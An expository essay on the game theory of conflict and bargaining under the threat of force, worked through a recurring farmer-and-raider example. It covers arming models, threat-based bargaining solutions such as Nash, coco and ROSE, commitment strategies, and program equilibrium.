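Skaperdas's 1992 paper showed that two agents need not arm against each other even if they meet only once and no law protects what they produce. This requires that the first unit of arms not be worth making, but it doesn't require trust or fear of later punishment.

Take the payoff $p_i B$ at the point where nobody has any arms. A month of arming raises side i's chance of winning by some proportion and lowers the harvest by some proportion. The agents stay unarmed if, for each of them, the proportional gain is no larger than the proportional loss:

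$$\frac{\partial p_i / \partial G_i}{p_i} \;\le\; \frac{\beta_i}{\beta_1 R_1 + \beta_2 R_2}.$$

The ratio form can never satisfy this condition, because the first unit of arms is infinitely effective against an unarmed opponent. With the difference form, the left-hand side is k/2. When the farmer and the raider each have 12 months and grow 4 sacks and 1 sack a month, the possible harvest is 60 sacks. A month of arming by the farmer reduces that harvest by one fifteenth, while a month of arming by the raider reduces it by only one sixtieth. The raider is therefore more tempted to arm, and peace requires k to be at most 1/30. If they were equally productive, k could be as high as 1/12.

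Peace thus requires that arms not be very effective and that both parties contribute a good deal to what they produce. Skaperdas also found that agents can cooperate even when one dominates the other. If k is 1/20, the raider spends about 9 months of the year arming, while the farmer makes no arms. The farmer's time is worth so much in the field that, given what the raider does, arming would leave him with less. They produce 51 sacks, of which the raider gets about 31 and the farmer 20.

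Peace here means only that nobody arms. At k = 1/30 neither side arms, but each still has an even chance of taking the whole harvest. The farmer grows 48 sacks and gets 30 on average, which is still three times what he got in the arms race under the ratio form.

A very large gap in productivity makes this kind of peace unlikely. If the farmer grew 100 sacks a month, a month of the raider's work would be less than a thousandth of the possible harvest, and almost any useful weapon would be worth making. Peace isn't systematically more likely when agents need each other's work more (greater complementarity in production), according to a summary of Hirshleifer's results on UCLA Economics' memorial page, *Jack Hirshleifer*.

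### Walls as well as weapons

In the models so far, the same arms serve for attack and defence. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Swords or Plowshares?*, separate weapons, which people use to take others' property, from fortifications, which only protect one's own. They study when an equilibrium can exist in which nobody makes offensive weapons and everyone's property is fully secure.

To see how this could work, let only the farmer's crop be open to attack, and let him build walls before the raider decides whether to make weapons. If he spends H months on walls and the raider spends G months on weapons, the raider takes the share

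$$\frac{G}{G + aH}$$

of the crop, where a is how many months of weapons it takes to match one month of walls. If a is 20, two months of building are enough. The farmer grows 40 sacks in the remaining ten months, and the raider's first month of weapons would bring in slightly less than the 1 sack it costs. The raider farms instead, and the farmer keeps all 40 sacks.

If a is 1, complete safety would take 9.6 months of building and leave the farmer with 9.6 sacks. He does better to build for 6 months, grow 24 sacks and keep 12. Whether he deters the raider or puts up with some theft depends on how much work walls take compared with weapons. It also depends on how much the raider could grow himself, since one who can grow very little is harder to deter. Grossman and Kim (1995), in *Predation and Accumulation*, also stress that deterrence uses up resources even when it is the better choice,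 and find that it can slow the build-up of productive capital.

At the other extreme, an agent may produce nothing and live only by preying on others, as the Vikings and the Mongols seem to have done at some stages of their history. Grossman and Kim (1996), in *Predation and production*, ask when this happens. They quote Adam Smith's remark that a wealthy nation is "of all nations the most likely to be attacked". Smith had in mind attacks by poorer neighbours, but a weaker party would also need walls against a stronger one. A large enough advantage in attack has the same effect as a very low *a*, and then the weaker party cannot make itself safe with any wall within its means.

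### When anarchy lasts

Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, examines when anarchy can last. He defines anarchy as a situation in which people can take resources and defend what they hold, with no authority over them to set rules. Each participant settles into a balance between producing and fighting, so he does not regard anarchy as chaos. The balance lasts only if decisiveness is low and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise anarchy dissolves, either into a formless state he calls "amorphy" or into something more organised, such as a hierarchy.

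The two conditions are connected because higher decisiveness leads to more arming, which leaves less to live on. Suppose two people each have 12 months and can produce 1 sack a month. They end up with 6 sacks each at m = 1, but only 3 at m = 3. If each needs 5 sacks to get through the year, they survive in the first case and starve in the second, even though they are evenly matched in both.

When one side is far stronger, the weaker side is likely to fall below the minimum first. Against a farmer a hundred times as capable, the raider in the earlier table receives 109 sacks on average at m = 1, easily enough to survive. At m = 4 it receives about 10, less than the 12 it would produce in 12 months of peaceful farming. If the raider needs 11 sacks to survive, the two cannot reach a lasting balance, even though the raider could have survived by farming in peace.

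## Threats and how they move the terms of a deal

Arms move the disagreement point because they change who would win a fight. An agent can also move it by announcing what it will do if the other side refuses a deal. The threat may be something the agent would do anyway, such as fighting for the crop, or something that would hurt both sides.

### Threats and offers

A robber who demands a purse and a shopkeeper who asks two dollars for a loaf both attach a condition to what they will do, but the robber makes a threat and the shopkeeper makes an offer. The philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished the two in *Coercion* (1969) by comparing a proposal with the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the other person worse off than in that course of events, and an offer if accepting it would leave them better off. The robber's victim would normally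 expect to keep both purse and life, but the customer would not expect free bread.

Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline. Suppose the raider gives no help and proposes to stay away in return for 7 of the farmer's 10 sacks. This is a threat compared with a quiet year, in which the farmer keeps all 10. But if the raider comes every autumn and the farmer can expect a fight that leaves him 2 sacks on average, the proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens, because it leaves him 3.

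"Expected" can mean what we predict or what morality requires, and Nozick wanted the word to cover both. He looked at two cases in which they come apart:

- An owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. Going by prediction, this is an offer. But morality requires that there be no beatings at all, and by that standard it is a threat.
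- A dealer sells drugs to an addict every day, and one day will hand them over only if the addict beats somebody up. Going by prediction, this is a threat, because the addict could count on buying the drugs for money. But morality doesn't require anyone to supply him, so by that standard it is an offer.

Most people would probably call both proposals threats. Nozick suggested that when the two baselines differ, we should use the one the recipient prefers. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but it is hard to see why the recipient's preference should decide whether a proposal is a threat.

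In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer kept only the moral baseline, so that a threat is a proposal to leave people worse off than they have a right to be. David Zimmerman had already objected to moral baselines in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981). We often want to say that a proposal is wrong because it is coercive, which is circular if we must first decide what is wrong in order to know what is coercive. Zimmerman asked instead whether the person making the proposal is also keeping the other from something better. Suppose a man kidnaps a worker, leaves him on an island, and the next day offers him a badly paid job there. That offer is coercive, but the same offer from an employer who had no part in the kidnapping is not. By this test, the raider who comes every autumn is coercing the farmer, because the raider is the reason the farmer can't expect 10 sacks.

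### Nash's model of threats

Game theorists use the word "threat" more loosely. In Nash's 1953 theory, a threat is whatever a party will do if the talks fail, whether or not it harms anyone. Each party chooses a threat and tells the other what it is, and then they bargain. The disagreement point is the outcome that would result if both parties carried out their threats. Nash derived the solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation as a non-cooperative game.

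To see which plans the parties will choose, we start from the bargaining stage. For the raider, the formula for the Nash bargaining solution rearranges to

$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_r - d_f),$$

and the farmer gets the rest of V. Each party gets half the total, plus or minus half the difference between the disagreement payoffs. The raider therefore wants a plan that makes $d_r - d_f$ as large as possible, and the farmer wants one that makes it as small as possible. Their interests at this stage are directly opposed, even though both want a deal afterwards. In a game of pure opposition there is a single result that each side can guarantee itself (if we allow them to randomise), so Nash's model predicts a single division.

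With the raider's help, the total is 14 sacks. Suppose that besides going home or fighting for the crop, the raider can burn down the farm. This would destroy the crop along with buildings and tools worth 7 sacks, and the raider would lose the equivalent of 1 sack.

| Raider's plan if talks fail | Disagreement point (farmer, raider) | Deal (farmer, raider) |
|---|---|---|
| Go home | 10 and 0 | 12 and 2 |
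| Fight for the crop | 2 and 6 | 5 and 9 |
| Burn the farm | −7 and −1 | 4 and 10 |

Burning the farm is the worst of the three plans for the raider to carry out, but threatening it gets him the best deal. Burning would leave him 7 sacks worse off than fighting would, and the farmer 9 sacks worse off. The raider gains half a sack in the deal for each sack by which a plan hurts the farmer more than it hurts him, so threatening to burn gets him 1 more sack than threatening to fight. If he lost 4 sacks outright by burning the farm, instead of 1, that threat would get him only 8.5 sacks and he would do better to threaten a fight.

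The farmer can make threats too. Suppose he plans to plough the crop under as soon as the raider attacks. A fight would then destroy the whole crop, so they would divide the harvest 7 and 7. If there were a court, the same plan would lower the farmer's share from 12 to 7. The plan also wouldn't help against a raider who means to burn the farm, since the crop would be lost either way.

If the talks failed, the raider would rather fight than burn. Esteban and Sákovics (2008), in *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict*, point out that Nash has to introduce an umpire who makes the parties carry out their threats. The extra sack depends on the farmer believing that something would make the raider carry out his threat.

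Howard Raiffa and Reinhard Selten also proposed solutions for games with threats. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that all these solutions coincide with Nash's when the players can pay each other. They split the game into a team part, in which the players have the same interests, and a competitive part, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. For the farmer and the raider, the team part is worth 7 sacks each. In the competitive part, the raider can secure a lead of 6 sacks by threatening to burn the farm, so the farmer gives him half of that lead, 3 sacks. The farmer ends up with 4 sacks and the raider with 10. This division is called the coco value, short for "cooperative-competitive".

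*Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) studies a version for any number of players. In that paper, a group has an "effective threat" if it can guarantee itself a higher total payoff than everyone else combined when the two sides play against each other. If no group can do this, the value gives all players the same amount. The value also reflects what players lose by harming others. The raider would get 10.5 sacks if he lost nothing by burning the farm.

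### Seizing first and trading afterwards

A raider who threatens to burn a farm hopes never to do it. Houba and Luttens apply Nash's model to a strong agent who does use force. She first takes goods from a weaker agent, and then the two trade. What she takes determines the disagreement point, which is what each agent keeps if they fail to agree on a trade.

In their example there are 4 units each of two goods, say grain and cloth, and the weak agent holds all of it at the start. Both agents like a mixture. The strong agent values a bundle at the amount of grain times the amount of cloth, and the weak agent values one at the square root of his grain plus the square root of his cloth. There is a limit to what she can seize. She can take g units of grain and c units of cloth only if

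$$4g + 3c \le 16.$$

If the stronger agent has no bargaining power, the weak agent dictates the terms of trade and leaves her exactly as well off as she was after the seizure. She therefore seizes the bundle she likes best, which is 2 units of grain and 8/3 of cloth. Trade then brings her to about 2.31 units of each good and leaves him with about 1.69 of each.

If she has all the bargaining power, she dictates the terms, and he ends up exactly as well off as he was after the seizure, so she benefits from a seizure that leaves him worse off. She takes all 4 units of cloth and only 1 of grain. This bundle is worth 4 to her, compared with 5.33 for the one she likes best, but it leaves him with 3 units of grain and no cloth. He is now willing to give up 2.25 units of grain for 0.75 of cloth. She ends up with 3.25 units of each good and he with 0.75. If she had seized her favourite bundle, the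 same bargaining power would have brought her only about 2.35 of each.

The strong agent seizes the goods whose loss hurts the weak agent most, even though she would rather have others. The deal also gives her more than she could have taken by force, since 3.25 units of each good is far beyond the limit on what she can seize. If the weak agent could use grain and cloth only together, the seizure would leave him with nothing of value, and she would end up with everything.

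Between these two extremes, she shifts gradually from seizing the bundle she likes best to seizing the one that hurts him most. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle model is rarely a good guide to what people hold when trade begins, because the strong agent stops taking what she likes best as soon as she has any bargaining power. Their result also limits what redistribution can achieve, because a government cannot maintain an efficient division that the strong agent is able and willing to overturn.

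In the model, the strong agent can seize goods only once. If she could seize again after the talks failed, she would exchange the cloth and the single unit of grain for the bundle she likes better. The weak agent would know this and have less reason to accept her terms.

### Division rules and the incentive to arm

Making weapons takes labour, so a threat can use up resources even if nobody carries it out. Anbarci and colleagues ask whether two sides would arm less if they expected to settle by a different rule. In their model, both sides claim the same piece of land. Each divides its labour between making guns and farming, and they then split the land peacefully, knowing what each could expect from a fight.

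The rules use two numbers for each side. A side's threat payoff is what it expects from fighting, and its ideal payoff is the most it could get if the other side received only its own threat payoff.

- Split the surplus: both sides gain the same amount over their threat payoffs.
- Equal sacrifice: both sides give up the same amount from their ideal payoffs.
- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: both sides get the same fraction of the way from threat payoff to ideal payoff.

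These rules all agree when grain is freely transferable. If the threat is a fight, the farmer's ideal payoff is 14 − 6 = 8 sacks and the raider's is 14 − 2 = 12. Subtracting 3 sacks from each gives 5 and 9 again. The rules differ when each extra acre adds less to a side's harvest than the one before.

Suppose two sides are dividing 100 acres of land, a side with *a* acres harvests √*a* tonnes, and the winner of a fight would take everything. At even odds, all three rules give each side 50 acres. If one side's chance of winning rises to 60 per cent, its share rises to 64 acres when they split the surplus, 61 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and 58 under equal sacrifice. The gain is smallest under equal sacrifice, where the threat payoffs matter only through their effect on the ideal payoffs.

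Anbarci and colleagues prove that two identical sides arm most when they split the surplus and least under equal sacrifice. Each side gets half the land under either rule, so the arms are wasted and both sides are best off under equal sacrifice. Diplomats often declare that threats have no place in a negotiation, even though their governments still arm. On this account, such declarations may do some good, apart from any moral reason to discount threats, by helping to maintain a norm under which arms count for less and both sides buy fewer of them.

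The case for such a norm is weaker when the sides are unequal. In numerical examples, Anbarci and colleagues found that when the sides differ substantially, there may be no rule that is best for both. Their model also takes the rule as given, so it doesn't explain why a side that gains from a rule that rewards strength would accept a different one.

*Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* extends the comparison to sides that can also gain by trading with each other. If those gains are large enough, equal sacrifice, splitting the surplus, or both can support peace without arming. The sides always arm under the Nash bargaining solution, and they arm under every rule compared when the gains from trade are small.

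### Letting strength divide the surplus as well

Esteban and Sákovics see a different problem with Nash's theory, which is that strength determines the disagreement point but has no further influence on how the parties divide the surplus. In their example, two siblings inherit 10 euros. If they went to court, 7 euros would go on lawyers and other costs, the sibling with the better lawyer would get 2, and the other would get 1. The Nash bargaining solution splits the 7 euros equally, so the siblings get 5.5 and 4.5.

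Esteban and Sákovics argue that since neither sibling will accept less than they would get in court, they may as well set aside 2 euros for one and 1 for the other. That leaves 7 in dispute. Going to court over those 7 might waste 4 and again leave the siblings with 2 and 1, so they set those aside too. If they keep going, they end up with 20/3 and 10/3 euros, the same two-to-one ratio in which the court would divide what was left after costs.

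A fight would leave the farmer 2 sacks and the raider 6. If a fight over any part of the harvest would go the same way, the farmer gets 3.5 sacks in the deal and the raider 10.5. This split doesn't depend on how much a fight destroys, whereas the split under the Nash bargaining solution does. The raider gains nothing by threatening to burn the farm, because the solution depends on what he would really do if the talks failed, which is fight. The solution therefore doesn't reward empty threats, but it leaves the weaker party worse off than Nash's solution does.

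The argument also depends on the parties respecting what they have already set aside, even while they fight over the rest. Esteban and Sákovics point out that countries at war sometimes agree to spare civilian targets or avoid certain weapons. Siblings can rely on a court to enforce a partial agreement. But a raider strong enough to take the crop can also take the sacks set aside for the farmer, and if he does, the procedure cannot start.

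### Making cruelty unprofitable

In the LessWrong post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous author Diffractor objects that the coco value rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other. Suppose someone gains a new action that doesn't affect him but that another person would pay $1,000 to avoid. Under the coco value, he can then demand $500 for not using it.

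Diffractor traces the problem to one of the conditions behind the coco value, that having more options can never leave a player worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If one car has no steering wheel, through no fault of the driver's, any sensible opponent swerves. Once that driver gets a steering wheel, the opponent can reasonably expect him to swerve some of the time, so the extra option can leave him worse off. Similarly, we might pay off someone who had no choice but to hurt us, but not someone who could easily have done something else. One reader replied that an agent free to choose its policy in advance can decide never to swerve, which makes the threat real.

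The obvious remedy is to count only threats that each party would want to carry out, given what the other is doing. The disagreement point must then be an equilibrium, and the parties split the surplus from there. The raider would fight, so he gets 9 sacks and gains nothing from being able to burn the farm. But a game may have many equilibria, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

Another difficulty is that a tiny change in the payoffs can greatly change the deal. Suppose a fight still leaves the farmer 2 sacks but is worth only slightly more than nothing to the raider. The raider would fight if talks failed, so the disagreement point is about 2 for the farmer and 0 for the raider, and the deal is about 8 and 6. If the fight is worth slightly less than nothing to him, he would go home instead, so the disagreement point is 10 and 0, and the deal is 12 and 2.

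Diffractor later proposed the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction", which avoids this jump. Imagine that a coin decides which player moves first. The first player chooses an action and pays the other to respond in the way that makes their total payoff largest. The payment is just enough to make this as good for the other player as whatever response would otherwise suit them best. The most that player 1 can gain by moving first is therefore

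$$E_1 = \max_{a_1}\Big[\max_{a_2}(u_1 + u_2) - \max_{a_2} u_2\Big],$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the players' actions (which they may randomise) and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their payoffs. The second player can then propose a joint plan that is better still, and keeps whatever it adds. Averaging over the two orders gives player 1

$$\tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}(E_1 - E_2).$$

This looks like Nash's formula, but what each player could extract by moving first takes the place of the disagreement payoffs.

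Suppose only the raider can act and the farmer can only pay him. The most the raider can get on his own is 6 sacks, by fighting, so the farmer pays him 6 to help with the harvest instead and keeps 8. This is the same division as when the raider could get nothing from endless talks and had to choose to break them off and attack. Burning the farm would bring the raider less than fighting, so it doesn't affect the deal.

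| Solution | If the raider can fight (farmer, raider) | If he can also burn the farm |
|---|---|---|
| Nash (1953) and the coco value | 5 and 9 | 4 and 10 |
| Esteban and Sákovics | 3.5 and 10.5 | 3.5 and 10.5 |
| ROSE value | 8 and 6 | 8 and 6 |

For games in which only one player can act, Diffractor proved that the ROSE value is the only solution that meets five conditions. One condition is that the solution stays the same if the players gain ways to destroy each other's payoffs at no loss to themselves. Under the ROSE value, the raider still gets the full value of what he could seize, so the farmer remains worse off than he would be with a court.

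Some threats still work when both players can act. A player who moves first can prepare an action that ruins the other under every response except surrender. Diffractor accepts this, but notes that the reward then depends on what the threatener could gain rather than on how much the victim would suffer. Suppose an action would bring one player $10 and cost the other $100, and both would otherwise have nothing. The ROSE value gives the player who could take the action $10 for refraining, whereas the coco value gives $55.

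Another objection to the ROSE value is that it can give someone almost nothing for a valuable contribution. Suppose a baker has already baked a loaf and can only hand it over or throw it away. Both options are worth nothing to him, so the customer needs to pay him only a cent. Similarly, if the raider couldn't fight, he would get almost nothing for help that adds 4 sacks to the harvest.

The reply is that the baker should strike the deal before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, he can phone the customer and bake only if she promises him $1.01. If there is an even chance that she will want the loaf, she can promise $1.01 whether or not she wants it, or $2.02 only if she does. The baker then covers his costs, but almost all the gain from the sale still goes to the customer.

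We could also model the sale as a game in which nothing changes hands unless both sides name the same price. The ROSE value then puts the price halfway between what the loaf is worth to each of them, as the Nash bargaining solution does. But this game gives the baker a veto over what happens to the loaf, which amounts to assuming he owns it.

A baker who can give a customer his loaf or bin it faces the same payoffs as a vandal who can leave alone or smash a loaf she already has. In both cases, the customer ends up with a loaf or without one, and the man doesn't care which. The coco value gives each man half of what the loaf is worth to her, and the ROSE value gives each of them almost nothing. A solution that depends only on actions and payoffs can't reward the baker without also rewarding the vandal, so to treat them differently, we need to know whose loaf it was.

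## Commitment: binding oneself to attack, to refuse or to refrain

The raider's threat to burn the farm gets him an extra sack only if the farmer believes it, and the farmer knows the raider would rather fight than burn the farm. To make the threat believable, the raider needs a commitment, meaning a step that binds his later choice, even to something he would not want to do when the time came.

### Binding oneself first

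Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the advantage in a negotiation often goes to whoever can give up their own freedom to concede. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has become poorer in options and richer in money. (The seller could still pay the third party to cancel the bet, so the buyer should pick someone who is hard to reach.)

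Real bargainers use cruder devices to commit themselves. Union leaders may persuade their members that only an incompetent negotiator would accept less than $2. The leaders then can't accept less without losing their jobs. Governments stir up public opinion before a summit for much the same reason. These commitments work only if the other side can see them.

Commitment can move the deal only within the range set by what each side expects from a fight. If the farmer can bind himself first to keep nearly 8 of the 14 sacks, the raider, who expects 6 from a fight, does slightly better by accepting. If the raider binds himself first, he can get nearly 12. Either of them gains about 3 sacks by committing first, compared with splitting the surplus. But no commitment to refuse will get the farmer the 12 sacks he would have under a court, because the raider would rather fight than accept 2.

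### What strength does to each kind of commitment

An agent may bind itself to attack if the other side refuses, to refuse no matter what the other side threatens, or to refrain from taking what it could take. People often speak of these as a single ability, "commitment power", but a large gap in capability affects them differently.

A strong agent has less need to bind itself to attack, because it would carry out many of its threats anyway. The raider needs commitment to make his threat to burn the farm credible, but not his threat to fight. Weak agents can use this kind of commitment too, since a threat need not hurt its target more than it hurts the person making it. Schelling describes someone who visibly carries explosives that would kill both him and any assailant. A farmer could rig his barn so that a break-in burns the grain. That would commit him to destroying the crop if attacked,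 which raises his share from 5 sacks to 7. This works only if the raider can't disarm the barn or arrive before the farmer has rigged it, and a much more capable raider could probably do one or the other.

Refusing is the obvious defence against extortion. Schelling remarks that a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he never finds at home, and some trucks carry signs saying that the driver has no control over the lock. Whether refusing works depends on who commits first. If a farmer is known to ignore threats of arson, the raider has no reason to bind himself to arson, and the farmer keeps 5 sacks rather than 4. But if the raider has already bound himself, he burns the farm down when the farmer refuses.

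Refusal is much less effective against seizure, because the raider fights to gain 6 sacks, not to influence the farmer. A farmer who refuses every deal will have to fight, and will get 2 sacks on average. As the gap in strength grows, more of the stronger agent's threats become worth carrying out for their own sake, so refusal protects the weaker agent from fewer of them.

A commitment to refrain is a promise, and strength makes such a promise harder to believe. Schelling points out that companies count the right to be sued among their privileges, because nobody would lend to a company that nobody could sue. Nobody can hold the raider to his promise. Suppose the two settle on 5 sacks for the farmer and 9 for the raider, but the raider can come back once for the farmer's 5. If a second fight would again destroy 2 sacks, the farmer could expect 0.75 from it and the raider 2.25. Splitting equally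 the 2 sacks saved by not fighting would leave the farmer with 1.75. That is less than the 2 sacks he expects from rejecting the first deal and fighting at once, assuming that a fight settles things for good. So the farmer rejects the deal, and the raider, unable to bind himself, can expect only 6 sacks instead of 9.

Some devices can partly replace a promise. Two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless, and parties who don't trust each other can exchange small favours one at a time so that neither risks much. Neither device helps much when one side can take everything in a single move, or when power is about to shift.

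### When both sides try to commit

If two bargainers can each bind themselves, they may do so at the same moment. Schelling imagined them negotiating by post, with each letter becoming binding when its sender signs it. If their letters cross, both can be committed to demands that add up to more than there is to divide.

Vincent Crawford formalized this in 1982. In his model, both sides announce demands, and if the demands clash, each decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's offer. Backing down carries a penalty. Neither side knows its size when making a demand, and each later learns only its own. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reports Crawford's result that the parties may fail to agree, and that when a high penalty is unlikely, every equilibrium carries some risk of failure. Even weak commitments can do harm, because an attempt that seldom holds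 seems to risk little, so both sides make one.

*Causes of War* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2024) explains how Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen sharpened the prediction in 2008. In their model, each attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with probability q. Both sides try to commit, and each demands the most that an uncommitted opponent would accept. Both attempts succeed with probability q², and the result is a war that neither side chose.

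In the farmer and raider example, let q be one half and ignore the small cost of trying. If only the raider's attempt succeeds, the farmer gets 2 sacks and the raider gets 12. If only the farmer's succeeds, the farmer gets 8 and the raider gets 6. If neither succeeds, they settle on the usual 5 and 9, and if both do, they fight and expect 2 and 6. The table gives the average number of sacks for the farmer and the raider.

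| | Raider doesn't try | Raider tries |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer doesn't try | 5 and 9 | 3.5 and 10.5 |
| Farmer tries | 6.5 and 7.5 | 4.25 and 8.25 |

Each party gains by trying to commit, whatever the other does, but when both try, each ends up 0.75 sacks worse off than if neither had. The raider's greater strength doesn't change this. Whoever commits successfully captures the whole surplus of 6 sacks, so the weaker party is just as tempted to try as the stronger one.

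The two sides would like to agree beforehand not to try to commit themselves. Baliga and Sjöström follow Schelling in ruling this out, arguing that such moves are part of the bargaining itself and there is no earlier stage at which to ban them. Their example is the Ohio River Valley in the 1750s, where Britain and France sent expeditions and built forts to stake out claims. Local clashes followed, neither government could back down, and the two went to war without meaning to.

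They also find that making war more destructive can make it more likely. The side that hasn't committed will give up more to avoid such a war, so a successful commitment wins more, and more parties try to commit. They prove this for evenly matched sides that each know their own cost of trying but not the other's. If a fight destroyed 6 of the farmer's 10 sacks instead of 2, a successful commitment would be worth 5 sacks more than an even split of the surplus, up from 3.

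Small changes in the rules of these models matter a lot. In the alternating offers described earlier, the player who makes the first offer has the advantage. Miettinen and Perea (2015) let both players visibly commit before each round, at a small cost that rises with the share claimed, and the responder then has the advantage. Tatur, in *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, shows that as both players' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches a version of the Nash bargaining solution in which the players may have unequal weights.

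People who can commit seem to demand less than theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs divided 12 euros. One player proposed a division, and if the other refused it, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself to a minimum. A purely selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but most asked for about half. When both players could commit, they clustered even more tightly around half, and in the later rounds nearly every pair reached a deal. However, neither player could seize the other's money, and an equal split is a much more obvious point of agreement when neither side can use force.

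### When backing down is possible but costly

In most disputes a party can retreat from its demand, but it suffers a penalty for doing so. A politician loses votes, a union official may lose the job, and almost anyone loses face. Dutta (2023) models this in *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*. Both sides announce demands. If the demands clash, each side may stick to its own or accept the other's offer, and the penalty for accepting grows with the size of the retreat. If both stick, they make new demands in the next period.

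The penalty for retreating limits how much either side can demand, because an extreme demand leaves the other side with nothing to gain by backing down. Suppose the raider is about to get the whole surplus and the farmer asks for a small share of it. The farmer would get nothing by retreating, so he has no reason to do it. The raider would have to retreat only slightly, which is better than waiting another period, so the farmer gets his share.

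If the two know each other well enough to avoid pointless delay, they agree at once. Write $z_1$ and $z_2$ for their shares of the surplus, $k_1$ and $k_2$ for what each loses per unit conceded, and $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ for their discount factors. As the costs of retreat become very large, the division in the simplest version approaches

$$\frac{z_1}{z_2} = \frac{k_1}{k_2} \cdot \frac{1 - \delta_2}{1 - \delta_1}.$$

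The party that finds it harder to back down gets more, which agrees with Schelling, and the more patient party also gets more. Suppose the farmer and the raider each keep what they expect from a fight, 2 sacks and 6 sacks, and bargain over the other 6. If retreat costs the farmer twice as much as the raider and they are equally patient, the farmer gets 4 of those sacks and they end up with 6 and 8. But if hunger makes the farmer less patient, with a discount factor of 0.9 against the raider's 0.95, they split the 6 sacks evenly and end up with 5 and 9 again.

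Dutta assumes that a party is penalized for retreating within a round but not for opening the next round with a lower demand. This is plausible when the public notices an open retreat but not a quiet one. In the 1980s, Canada's public claim to sovereignty over its Arctic waters left its negotiators little room to maneuver in talks with the United States, but in a later round they escaped this constraint by sidestepping the issue.

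### Refusing with a calculated probability

A party that always refuses greedy demands gives up deals that would still be better than a fight, while one that always accepts them encourages greedier demands. A party can avoid both problems by refusing just often enough that greedy demands bring the other side no advantage.

Say the farmer and the raider have come to regard 9 sacks as the raider's share, and the raider now demands 11. If the farmer accepts with probability p and otherwise they fight, the raider expects 11p + 6(1 − p) sacks. This is no more than 9 if

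$$p \le \frac{9 - 6}{11 - 6} = 0.6.$$

So the farmer accepts at most 60 per cent of the time, and accepting slightly less often would make the demand a losing one for the raider. When the farmer faces the demand, he gets 3 sacks if he accepts and 2 if they fight, an average of 2.6. The policy leaves him with 0.4 sacks fewer than giving in would, whereas a flat refusal would leave him with a whole sack fewer. If the raider understands the policy, he has no reason to demand 11, and the farmer normally loses nothing by it.

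The policy is itself a commitment. Once the raider has made his demand, the farmer would rather accept and have 3 sacks than refuse and have 2, so something must bind him to the result of the draw. The refusal must also be final. If the raider can ask for 11 sacks and settle for 9 when the farmer refuses, he averages 10.2 and has reason to try. But a farmer who never reopens talks will miss some good deals, for example when the raider learns that he had misjudged the harvest.

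Honest disagreement also causes losses. If the farmer thinks the raider's proper share is 8 sacks and the raider sincerely thinks it is 9, the farmer accepts the demand for 9 only two times in three. They fight the rest of the time, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

The policy defends the 9 sacks, which already reflect the effect of force, since the raider would get 2 if a court protected the crop. The farmer can't defend the court's division the same way, because even if he refused every time, the raider would get 6 sacks by fighting. Calculated refusal can stop a strong agent from using commitments to get more than its strength already brings it, but it can't remove that underlying advantage.

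A raider who demands 11 whatever the farmer does is a harder problem. He may be too stupid to work out the farmer's policy, or he may have sent a messenger with no authority to discuss terms. Refusing doesn't deter him, so the farmer loses 0.4 sacks each time and gains nothing. But if the farmer makes an exception and gives in to such raiders, every clever raider has a reason to act stupid or hire a messenger.

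One reply is that the farmer should give in to stubbornness that arose by itself, as he would step aside for a falling rock, but not to stubbornness that somebody adopted to profit from his response. He may be unable to tell them apart. The raider can also reason the same way and decide to ignore the farmer's policy, so that the farmer has no reason to adopt it. Each wants to be the one who doesn't respond, and this reasoning gives the farmer no advantage over the raider.

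The farmer can at least work out when the policy is worth following without exceptions. If every raider would demand 11 sacks from a farmer who always gives in, refusing 40 per cent of the time saves 2 sacks for each raider it deters and loses 0.4 for each one it doesn't. The policy therefore leaves the farmer better off if it deters more than one raider in six. This calculation is much more useful to a farmer who meets many raiders than to one who will only ever meet a single, far stronger raider.

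### Agents that can read each other's code

Many of these difficulties arise because one side cannot show the other what it is bound to do. Computer programs could in principle make this visible. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

In the table of commitment attempts, this helps if both players submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, don't try to commit; otherwise try." The farmer then gets 5 sacks and the raider 9. A player who submits anything else faces an opponent who tries to commit, and can expect at most 4.25 sacks as the farmer or 8.25 as the raider, so neither gains by switching.

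Unfortunately, programs can support many other outcomes too. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) summarises the general result that players can reach any feasible outcome in equilibrium if it gives each at least what that player could guarantee alone. When a fight is the worst that can happen, this covers every efficient division from 2 and 12 to 8 and 6. If the raider's program can burn the farm, the farmer can no longer guarantee himself more than a loss of 7 sacks. Even a division of 0 and 14 then becomes possible, because transparency makes the threat of burning believable, just as it does promises.

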